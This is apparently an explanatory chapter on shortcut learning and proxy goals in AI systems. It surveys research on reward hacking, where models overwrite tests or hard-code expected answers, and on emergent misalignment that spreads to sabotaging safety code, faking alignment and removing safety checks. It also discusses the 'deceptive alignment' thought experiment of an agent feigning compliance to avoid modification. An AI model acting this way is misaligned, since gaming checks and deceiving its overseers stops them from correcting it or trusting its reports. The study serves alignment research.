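A language model can also carry over a correlate from earlier training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cross a small grid one step at a time to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials. In this setting 97.2% of its moves were optimal, but 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of trials, whereas a model indifferent to keys would do so about half the time.

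Reinforcement learning agents in an earlier experiment also collected keys they didn't need, but keys had helped those agents earn reward in that game. Nobody trained GPT-OSS-20B on these grids. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned the association between keys and progress found in many games, and didn't consistently suppress it in favour of its instructions. They didn't test this and studied only one model. Without the door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of trials, so the key looks more like a distraction that biases its moves than a rival goal.

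### Passing the test without doing the task

In programming tasks, passing the tests is a more consequential correlate, because a model that can edit files may be able to pass by changing the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures this exactly in a small task. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write a formula that uses each number once and equals the target. It can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test. Reward depends only on whether the test passes. The researchers check separately whether the formula is right, and count a pass with a wrong formula as cheating.

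Of eight models trained on this reward, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the task. Cheating was easy for all of them, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes tries, so a shortcut's availability here depends on the model's existing habits as well as on how hard the shortcut is. To change those habits, the researchers had models imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. Roughly 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, happened to cheat. Several models that hadn't learned to cheat before now did so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating in 96% of its answers, but Llama 3.1 8B still didn't learn to cheat.

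The cheating spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests there, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. In the number game the model had overwritten the test, while on HumanEval models copied the expected answers into their code. This is better evidence of a goal than the letter A example, because different actions led to the same result, a passed test. It is still evidence of a goal only in the behavioural sense. The models could have learned a general habit of looking for an easy way past the checker, and the experiment didn't look for a representation of reward inside the model.

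Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage kept cheating near zero and gave the best performance on the real task. Penalizing tampering during reinforcement learning also worked. Telling the model not to tamper reduced cheating too, but the strictest wording left it unable to solve the problems at all.

Teaching a model that cheating is wrong seems to give only weak protection if later training rewards cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS-20B in programming environments with exploitable tests, then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned a constitution with the rule "never game an evaluation" also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for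 following the constitution on other prompts. On text tasks unlike the programming environments, these versions still cheated less than the original model. They seem to have learned both to cheat and to follow the constitution, and to have done each most on tasks similar to those used to train it.

### From cheating to sabotage

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a Claude model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments from Anthropic's real training where those cheats earned reward. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned, and sabotaged code for safety research, though the training hadn't rewarded any of this. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations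 made the model behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted on its own.

Three measures worked: stopping the cheating itself, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the last of these, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread to sabotage. (It may depend on how the message reaches the model. Khursheed and colleagues cite later work in which documents that described cheating as acceptable did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.)

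*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version from an experiment at OpenAI, which compared two copies of an o3-mini model trained on the same kind of programming tasks. One copy had a grader that missed tampering, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a strict grader and almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main test for malicious answers, but the cheating copy was more likely to pretend it had used tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

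Sabotage is closer to a learned goal than anything the position study found, because the model has to choose suitable actions in situations unlike its training. The experiments don't settle what that goal would be. The model might have learned to pursue reward, or to act like the kind of character that cheats. Inoculation favours the second explanation, because it changes only what cheating implies about the model and leaves the cheating and the reward the same.

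### Why the broad lesson can be easier

Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had reported a similar effect without reinforcement learning and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a larger set chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security course.

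Wang and colleagues found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written example, so they suggest that training was activating something already in the model. To find it, they split GPT-4o's internal activity into many features and looked for those that had become more active. The feature with the strongest effect responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models less so.

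In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) asked why a model trained to give bad medical advice also changes its behaviour on other subjects. They could confine the change to medical advice, but only by adding a penalty for changing behaviour elsewhere. They then compared this narrow solution with the general one. The general solution was more efficient, meaning that it reached a lower training loss for a given size of parameter change, and more stable, meaning that its loss rose less when random noise disturbed that change. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text, which suggests that pretraining had already made the concept behind it useful.

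These results complicate the account of shortcuts. The models learned the general solution because "give reckless advice" is a simpler rule than "give reckless advice about medicine and careful advice about everything else", and data containing only medical questions can't distinguish them. But the easy feature was something like "a reckless or malicious person", which, unlike grass or a patch of texture, is abstract, applies to almost any subject, and is easy for people to recognise. A pretrained model has many such concepts available, so the simplest rule that fits the data may be a broad one. This can also help developers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a misaligned model behave almost normally again.

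Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the concept in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model processed identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and Nadaf recorded how its internal activity differed. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped hundreds of times more than chance would predict. Blocking these directions in the model's activity throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the untrained model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play a bad character at all.

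Nadaf's evidence on why the concept is easy to learn is weaker. The first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. A step on harmless chat moved it further in that direction than either, and after 375 steps the model trained on insecure code was no more misaligned than the one trained on educational code. Small changes to the weights along directions associated with misalignment altered the model's loss about seven times as much as changes along random directions. That fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that the concept matters for ordinary text, and it rules out the idea that the model drifts towards misalignment because such changes barely affect its loss.

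Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely the narrow and the broad behaviour are tied together. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or on sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them in others. The rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in other subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in trained subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.5, for instance, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions will do so on 31% of questions about home repairs, and one at 84% will do so on 50%. For each pair of subjects, the five models fell on roughly the same line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual forms of regularisation mostly moved a model along the line, so unsafe behaviour spread less only when the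 model had also learned less of it.

Training only the last few layers did make a difference. When models were trained on medical advice, β for home repairs was 0.37 if only the last three layers changed and 0.63 if only the first three did. But models that learned to flatter users on legal questions were about as sycophantic on everything else, whichever layers changed. If that holds for larger models, a reward model that gives higher scores to agreement in one kind of conversation could affect behavior in all the others.

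A model can generalize from harmless data to a broad character. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 right-leaning but factually defensible answers about economics. The model then gave extreme answers to open questions about social groups 28% of the time, up from 0%. Training on 100 answers that expressed a conservative taste in music raised this to 51%. Training on left-leaning answers about economics moved the model the other way on most topics. Putting a few training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its answers in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but less, so the original model already had the association and fine-tuning strengthened it.

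Not everyone agrees that misaligned models have picked up a concept. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. The breadth of the misalignment would then be partly a symptom of damage, though a model could both pick up a concept and be damaged. The effect is also uneven, and Nadaf cites work in which it mostly did not appear in open models.

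Most of this evidence consists of answers to questions, so it shows a broad trait more clearly than a goal. A model that advises someone short of money to rob a bank is playing a recognisable character, but it isn't trying to bring about a robbery. To show that such a model has a goal, researchers would need to give it a multi-step task, block its usual route, and see whether it finds another way to the same harmful result.

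## Whether the shortcuts are human-like or alien

Anyone who sees the photographs of cows at the shore can guess why the image tagger failed, because people associate cows with grass too. A shortcut that relies on something people would ignore or couldn't see is harder to anticipate, and engineers can't test for a shortcut until someone has thought of it. Networks rely on cues that people also use, on cues that people can see but give little weight, and on patterns too faint for people to notice.

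### Cues that people also use

Both people and networks use an object's typical surroundings to recognise it, but networks give them more weight. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people recognise objects faster where they expect to find them, but missing context changes their answers much less than it changes a network's.

Some language shortcuts look equally human-like. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 open-weight language models on everyday causal problems with a missing word. Both groups usually solved a problem in which soup gets warmer, but did badly on a nearly identical one in which the soup is on the table and gets colder. Someone reasoning from how heat behaves should get both right. The models also made much the same errors as one another, perhaps because they all learned from human-written text.

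### Cues that people can see but rarely use

People can see texture, but when it conflicts with shape they follow shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard ResNet-50. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested whether people would use other visible cues if the task rewarded it. They asked people to learn five categories of figures made of coloured patches grouped into segments. Both the overall shape and a second cue identified the category. Depending on the task, the second cue was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

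When the researchers removed the shape and left only the patch, segment or size cue, people scored between 20% and 24%, about chance. ResNet-50 had mostly learned this second cue. The researchers then made shape less useful by giving a fifth of the training figures no coherent shape, while the second cue still worked every time. People still ignored the second cue, but the network came to rely on it almost exclusively. The network preferred the more reliable cue even after pretraining on stylized images, which encourage the use of shape, and with all but its last layer frozen.

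In a further experiment, people struggled to learn some cues even though none of the figures had a meaningful shape to compete with them. They scored 99% when the colour of the whole figure gave the category and 52% when patch size did, but only 21% with segment colour and 17% with the single patch. The network learned all four cues. Another group of participants received a description of the cue, three seconds per figure instead of one, and a larger bonus, but still couldn't learn the segment-colour or single-patch cue. The researchers suspect that the task demands too much working memory, because a person has to extract several colours or positions from each figure and compare them with remembered examples.

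In one respect, the people in this experiment fit the usual description of a biased network better than the network did. They kept using a less reliable feature because it was easier for them to extract. They also tended to learn only one cue. When the cues were shape and the colour of the whole figure, and both were equally reliable, 13 people relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape. People and networks both neglect useful features, but they differ in which features they extract easily.

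A shortcut can be as small as a single pixel. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) enlarged small photographs to 224 × 224 pixels and changed one pixel in each, choosing its position and colour according to the category. Two standard networks, both pretrained on ImageNet, classified new pictures almost perfectly when the pixel was present. Without it, their accuracy fell to near chance, although ResNet-101 remained somewhat more accurate than the other network. When the researchers inserted the pixel of a different category, accuracy was at or below chance, which shows that the pixel had outweighed the rest of the image.

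In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) used the same weakness to stop others from training networks on private pictures. For each category, they found the pixel position and colour that differed most consistently from the original photographs, then set that pixel to that colour in every picture in the category. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered pictures scored 15.6% on normal ones, compared with 94.0% after normal training. A small vision transformer fell from 87.5% to 18.2%.

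Checking one number at a fixed position in the input is about the simplest rule a network can use, whereas people have no such access to individual pixels. A network's reliance on the pixel also depends on how it processes its input. When *Hiding a plane with a pixel* replaced a network's first layer with fixed edge filters modelled on the visual cortex, the network relied much less on the pixel but lost some overall accuracy. Both studies planted a cue that worked almost perfectly, so they show that networks will use such a cue when it is available, but not how often real photographs contain anything like it. The metal tokens in hospital X-rays are a natural example, as they are small and visible but irrelevant to anyone looking for pneumonia.

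### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a network gets it wrong. The alteration usually looks like faint noise, if a person can see it at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these failures come from patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had regarded such failures as quirks of a particular network with no connection to the real task.

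Their definition uses two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and a feature f that assigns a number to each picture x. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if y × f(x + δ) is still positive on average when an attacker adds a small change δ to each picture, chosen to make that value as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

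To find out whether networks can learn from such features alone, the team built a dataset that looks mislabelled to people. They altered each training picture just enough for a trained classifier to assign it to another class, then changed its label to that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. In one version of the dataset, the new class was random, and in the other, all pictures from the same original class got the same wrong class. The researchers trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on normal, correctly labelled ones.

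| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The last row is the most striking, because every image in that dataset is labelled as something other than what a person sees in it. A network that had learned to call anything dog-shaped a cat would get every normal dog wrong. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned something from the faint alterations that also helps to identify cats in unaltered photographs.

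Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a human-centred notion. Training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't favour features people recognise, such as ears, over equally predictive patterns that people can't see. The account also explains why an alteration designed for one network often causes errors in others, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. These patterns are a kind of shortcut, because an attacker can break their correlation with the label.

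### Bugs as well as features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that this can't be the whole explanation. He searched for alterations that fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way from different starting values, still give the right answer. These fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. The alterations also contained almost nothing that generalised. When he built the fixed-label dataset from them, a network trained on it got only 2.5% of normal pictures right and gave 75.9% of them the shifted label, as it would if it had learned from the visible objects.

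With the standard attack, the network in this test had both visible objects and hidden patterns available, and it still followed the objects more often (40.4%) than the patterns (23.7%). A different limit on the size of the alteration reversed the order. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are bugs. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the problem.

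Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the relabelling result and showed the difference by applying the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that engineers routinely use in training. Standard adversarial pictures kept their false label about 95% of the time, whereas about 86% of those designed not to fool other networks returned to the correct label. On CIFAR-10, weak attacks relied on bugs in a sizeable share of cases, while stronger attacks mostly manipulated predictive features.

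Another objection comes from *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a comment on the original paper, which argues that a network can learn from mislabelled pictures without any adversarial alteration. The second network might then be learning from the relabelled dataset what the first network had learned. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this restates their hypothesis, because the first network could pass on something useful only if the pictures contained useful features. The result also holds when the second network has a different architecture, so that network can't simply be recovering the first one's parameters.

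Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the hidden patterns are. They extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers and trained other networks on each kind by methods that need no labels, such as filling in missing parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features always reached at least 79% of the accuracy of networks trained on ordinary pictures, but with one method, those trained on non-robust features reached only 31% of it. Adversarial examples made for one training method also rarely fooled networks trained by another. The researchers therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to a training method. If that is right, an invisible cue found in a classifier is weak evidence about which invisible cues an agent trained by reward would use.

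Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer an explanation that makes the networks seem less alien. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the directions that stand for different features overlap slightly. An attacker can nudge many unrelated features at once, and the overlaps add up:

total effect = δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + δ₃ε₃ + …

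Here each δ is the size of a nudge to a feature, and each ε is that feature's overlap with the target feature. If 500 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.02, nudging each by 0.1 raises "cat" by 1, even though each nudge contributes only 0.002. The noise would then set off an otherwise sensible cat detector without reflecting any hidden property of cats.

Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made small artificial networks easier to attack, and that training these networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Their evidence from ResNet-18 is indirect, because nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network. They also propose that a new network learns from the relabelled pictures because they activate mixtures of useful detectors, but this is theoretical.

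There is still no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) again attributes them to a severe mismatch between machine and human perception. However, people may be able to perceive some of the patterns that machines use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would choose. They did well above chance on most of the images.

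### Rats, students and children

Animals also solve tasks in ways their trainers didn't intend. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were in fact smelling the different paints, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story is an anecdote from a personal communication by Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019. It illustrates how a cue can be obvious to the learner but missed by experimenters who rely on sight.

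Students' shortcuts are easier to recognise. Education researchers use the term surface learning for strategies such as memorising a history book without trying to understand it. Surface learning can help on a typical multiple-choice exam, so a student who understands less may get a higher grade. A more general test would reveal the difference in understanding, as an out-of-distribution test does for a network.

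Landau and colleagues found in 1988 that children's preference for shape starts early and strengthens with age, and psychologists still disagree about whether it is innate or learned. Intensive teaching of new categories can create the preference in very young children. Networks can also acquire it if they train on data in which names correspond to shapes. But in the *Feature blindness* experiments, networks gave up their preference for shape when the task favoured another cue, while adults kept theirs. Networks that behave like people after one round of training may therefore stop doing so after further training.

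### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Two observers can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Researchers usually measure the overlap with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images. If they agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

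Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed overlap. They also show that κ is noisy. With 400 images, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a widely used benchmark. After reanalysing the published data, they conclude that this gap is probably real but that many reported differences between models are not statistically significant. A large difference in accuracy also keeps κ low, whatever cues the two observers use.

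Newer models have caught up with people in accuracy, even on unfamiliar kinds of image. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions, such as mosaics built from other pictures, that are unlikely to appear even in huge collections of web images. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

Models' mistakes still differ from people's. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped image distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. They then measured similarity by averaging error consistency with how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like. CNNs resembled people more than vision transformers did under moderate distortion, but less under severe distortion. When images were severely blurred or noisy, the overlap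 between CNNs and people fell close to zero. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

Under moderate distortion, however, several models came close to human levels on the second measure, so when a model and a person both erred, they often named the same wrong object. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that people and models use some of the same visual features. It may also explain how CNNs that rely heavily on texture can look human-like on mildly distorted pictures, since texture and shape usually indicate the same object until the distortion becomes severe.

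### How foreign a proxy goal might look

How easily a network learns a feature depends on the form of its input and on what it has already learned. Some game-playing agents that appeared to seek yellow things may have been responding only to the green values in each image, so the obvious name for a proxy can be wrong. Language models learn from human writing, which makes many human concepts easy for them to learn, including the reckless character that models adopted after training on bad advice. These models therefore seem more likely to learn a proxy that people could put into words, such as pleasing the user or passing the test, than one that resembles noise.

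A network's concept can fit a familiar name and still cover cases that the human concept doesn't. Its concept of a satisfied user, for example, might match ours in every ordinary conversation but also respond to strange inputs that no person would count, as image classifiers respond to adversarial noise. A classifier receives such inputs mainly when an attacker makes them. An agent that searched for whatever its own network rated most highly might find them without an attacker, although the image experiments don't test this.

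People are more likely to catch a proxy they can understand, because they can build a situation that separates it from the intended goal, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. But an understandable proxy can still be dangerous. The wish for approval is easy to understand, but an AI system that pursued approval would have a reason to hide its mistakes from the people whose approval it sought.

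## The argument from shortcuts to goals, premise by premise

The experiments on shortcuts don't by themselves show that an AI system would acquire a cheap correlate of the goal its developers had in mind. That conclusion takes an argument with four premises:

1. Training favours the cheapest rule that fits the training data.
2. The intended goal has correlates that are cheaper and fit the data equally well.
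3. The bias that selects features for classification also selects goals.
4. Nothing in training separates the correlate from the intended goal.

If all four premises hold, a system trained to pursue the intended goal will probably pursue something correlated with it instead, and its behaviour in training won't reveal the difference.

### Versions of the argument

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* comes closest to this form. Its subject is trained networks that are themselves optimisers, which search for actions that score highly on an objective represented inside them. Developers choose the base objective, by which training scores the network. They don't choose the network's own objective, which the paper calls the mesa-objective:

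θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's parameters and π_θ is its policy, meaning how it chooses actions. Training searches for the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective, while the policy itself is whichever one does best on the mesa-objective. Training therefore doesn't select the mesa-objective directly, and all mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy get the same score.

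A network is proxy-aligned if it does well in training because its own objective correlates with the base objective. The dust-collecting robot cleans as a means to its objective. A network can also satisfy the base objective as a side effect of pursuing its own. For example, a robot whose objective is to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible leaves the floor clean, but given the chance, it would scatter the dust so that it could sweep again.

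The paper gives several reasons to expect proxies. Many objectives fit the same training, and some will be simpler than the intended one. Proxies also save computation. Humans, for example, evolved to care about food and pain, which are easy to act on, rather than about spreading their genes. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

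Ngo and colleagues put less weight on how simple a goal is. They expect systems to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward, and they describe three ways an unwanted goal could do so. The reward may contain the same error across many tasks. The goal may concern the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number a supervisor records. The goal may also concern something in the environment that correlates with reward, as acquiring resources does in many real tasks. Only the last closely resembles a classifier's reliance on the grass behind a cow, so their version of the argument could hold even if the evidence from classifiers turned out to be irrelevant.

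### What makes a goal cheap

Networks do tend to use features that are easy to extract, but how easy a feature is to extract depends on the learner. With more pretraining, for example, RoBERTa models came to prefer grammatical rules to superficial ones. A goal that would be hard to learn from random parameters might be easy to learn once a network has the relevant concept.

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate how little capacity a model would save by having a simpler goal. He is writing about schemers, systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later, but the estimate applies to other goals too. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average, so replacing honesty with a trivially simple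 goal would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even that is too high, because a capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand people and its own training. The relevant quantity is the number of extra bits needed to turn an existing concept into a goal, which writers on the subject call "pointing to" the concept. If a model had 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), each could have its own 50-bit label, so pointing to an average concept would take no more than 50 bits. Carlsmith concludes that the differences in simplicity between goals are plausibly very small.

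A difference in complexity that is small compared with the model can still have a large effect. In the strongly biased network with seven binary inputs, each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability. If goals followed the same pattern, a 50-bit disadvantage would make the intended goal about 10^15 times less likely than its simplest rival before any evidence. But on the compression account, a shortcut that 0.1% of examples contradict would lose a 50-bit advantage after about 4,400 examples, only four or five of which contradict it. So the extra bits needed to point to the intended goal could decide the outcome if training never separates the two goals, but would hardly matter otherwise. Both calculations assume that a goal has a definite length in bits, which nobody has measured in a real network.

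Carlsmith also asks what a very strong preference for simple goals would imply. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training would tend to produce systems with that goal, even if they were trained only to collect gold coins. He is sceptical of this, and most accounts of proxy goals involve something that mattered during training. One could reply that concepts become easier to adopt when they are relevant in training, but the intended goal is relevant throughout training, so it would benefit equally.

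He also warns against calling a goal simple merely because it is likely to be learned. The premise that training favours simple goals would then be true by definition and would predict nothing. For the premise to make predictions, researchers must be able to measure simplicity in advance, for example by counting how many examples a network needs to learn a feature in isolation. They have such measures for colours, digits and points of grammar, but not for honesty or the desire for approval.

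### Natural abstractions

*Alignment By Default*, a 2020 essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, questions the premise that the intended goal has correlates that are easier to learn, which seems obvious when the goal is as complicated as human values. His argument rests on natural abstractions, concepts that summarise the world so efficiently that many different learners would arrive at them. For example, the exact position of each molecule in a tree has no detectable effect on anything across a field, because noise drowns it out. The concept "tree" discards such details and keeps what matters at a distance.

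A network with limited capacity can predict much more if it works with summaries like this. Wentworth thinks this is why networks with different architectures and training data so often contain a neuron, or a direction in their activity, that responds to trees. Trees are extremely complicated, but the concept of a tree takes little capacity to represent for anything that has to model a landscape.

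He expects something similar for human values, because anyone who wants to predict people needs to know what they care about. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. (He has since narrowed the claim. He now endorses the view that the things people value are natural abstractions, and is undecided about "human values" as a whole.)

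If the intended goal is a natural abstraction, a network would gain little by learning a rough approximation of it, because it already has the accurate concept and would have to build the approximation separately. The preference for simple rules could then help developers. Human feedback is only a proxy for what people want, but the easiest way for a network to predict that feedback might be to use the model of human values it already has, "as a proxy for our proxy" in the essay's phrase.

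For this to work, the feedback has to be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy for the network to learn exactly how the feedback departs from them. Wentworth says it may not be possible to meet both conditions at once. He gave this route a 10–20% chance of success if the simple representation exists, and about 10% overall.

Another objection to the mechanism is that a system can have an accurate concept of the intended goal without pursuing it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes between internalising the base objective, where the system adopts it as its own, and modelling it, where the system only represents it. The paper illustrates the second case with an agent that moves around a small grid for five episodes. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. They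 can modify it only after the first or second episode, and will do so if it goes to B. If it goes to B straight away, it is corrected and reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A twice, it is left unmodified and can reach B in the remaining three episodes.

The paper calls this deceptive alignment. It requires an agent that has an objective extending beyond the next modification, knows what training selects for, and expects the threat of modification to end. Such behaviour is more feasible if the agent has a good concept of the intended goal, since it needs that concept to know how to behave.

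These two positions are compatible, because one is about what a network represents and the other is about what it pursues. Retraining the last layer of bird classifiers showed a simpler version of this gap, since the networks had represented birds well but still relied too much on the background. But the grid example starts with an agent that already has B as its objective. To explain why a system would have such an objective when an accurate concept of the intended goal was available, we have to suppose that the objective was learned earlier or fitted the training better.

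The natural abstraction argument is also limited. It gives a reason not to expect a network to learn a blurred version of honesty, but no reason to expect it to learn honesty rather than another sharp concept that is useful for predicting people, such as "what this user will approve of".

### Before or after the concepts

Whether goals follow the same bias as features depends on what the network has learned by the time its goals form. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* predicts that proxies will come first. Training improves each part of a network given the current state of the others, so parts that depend on few others tend to develop first. A network pursuing a proxy has to model how its actions affect the proxy, and to pursue the intended goal by means of the proxy, it also has to model how the proxy affects that goal. A network might therefore become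 good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps become aligned later.

Evolution is the usual example. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness and saw nothing that would have let them infer that DNA existed, so natural selection could hardly have made fitness their goal. It gave them goals that were easier to instill and that used the senses they had. The agent in the coin game, which learned everything from scratch, is a similar case.

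Language models learn in the opposite order. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), points out that pretraining on human writing gives them concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. He accepts that a model can understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but thinks that learning them early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

If goals form before the network has good concepts, the evidence from classifiers trained from scratch applies fairly directly to goals. We should expect goals built from whatever is easy to extract, such as a position on the screen, and they may outlast the stage of training that produced them, as some agents' preferences for colours and shapes did. If good concepts come first, training mostly selects among concepts the network already has, and it will probably err by selecting the wrong one. Emergent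 misalignment, in which models took on a reckless character they could already represent, looks like an error of this kind.

Both orders could occur in the same system. A language model has learned what honesty is before reinforcement learning begins, but it may have learned nothing about the particular program that will grade its code. It would learn about that program while reward is shaping its behaviour.

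Goals also differ from features in what happens when other parts of the system improve. Ngo and colleagues describe a system with one part that predicts a plan's consequences and another that evaluates them. If the evaluation is wrong, better predictions make the system more competent at pursuing the wrong thing. A classifier that learns better features usually makes fewer mistakes, so evidence from classifiers may lead us to underestimate the harm a wrong goal can do.

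Some critics object that there is no separate goal for training to select. On their view, a network learns many responses to situations, and "goal" is a name observers give to the overall pattern. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot make a frog aim at flies rather than at small black dots. The critics answer that there is no fact about what the frog aims at beyond how it behaves. Even if they are right, a frog that snaps at every small black dot will also snap at a pellet. The critics' view weakens arguments that depend on a hidden planner, but it makes the shortcut experiments more relevant, because they measure how training in some situations determines behaviour in others.

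### Whether training separates the two

Putting the coin in random places in 2% of training levels largely stopped the coin-game agents from running past it. Optimists take this as a sign that a little varied data is enough to fix the problem. The agents don't seem to have learned any of the countless strange rules that also fit those levels, such as going for the coin except on layouts that never came up in training.

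One objection is that coins are an easy case, because the experimenters could move the coin and the reward was still correct wherever it was. To separate honesty from its correlate in the same way, developers need situations where the two lead to different answers, and someone has to know which answer is honest. Developers can often arrange this for questions with known answers, but not for questions that nobody can yet check.

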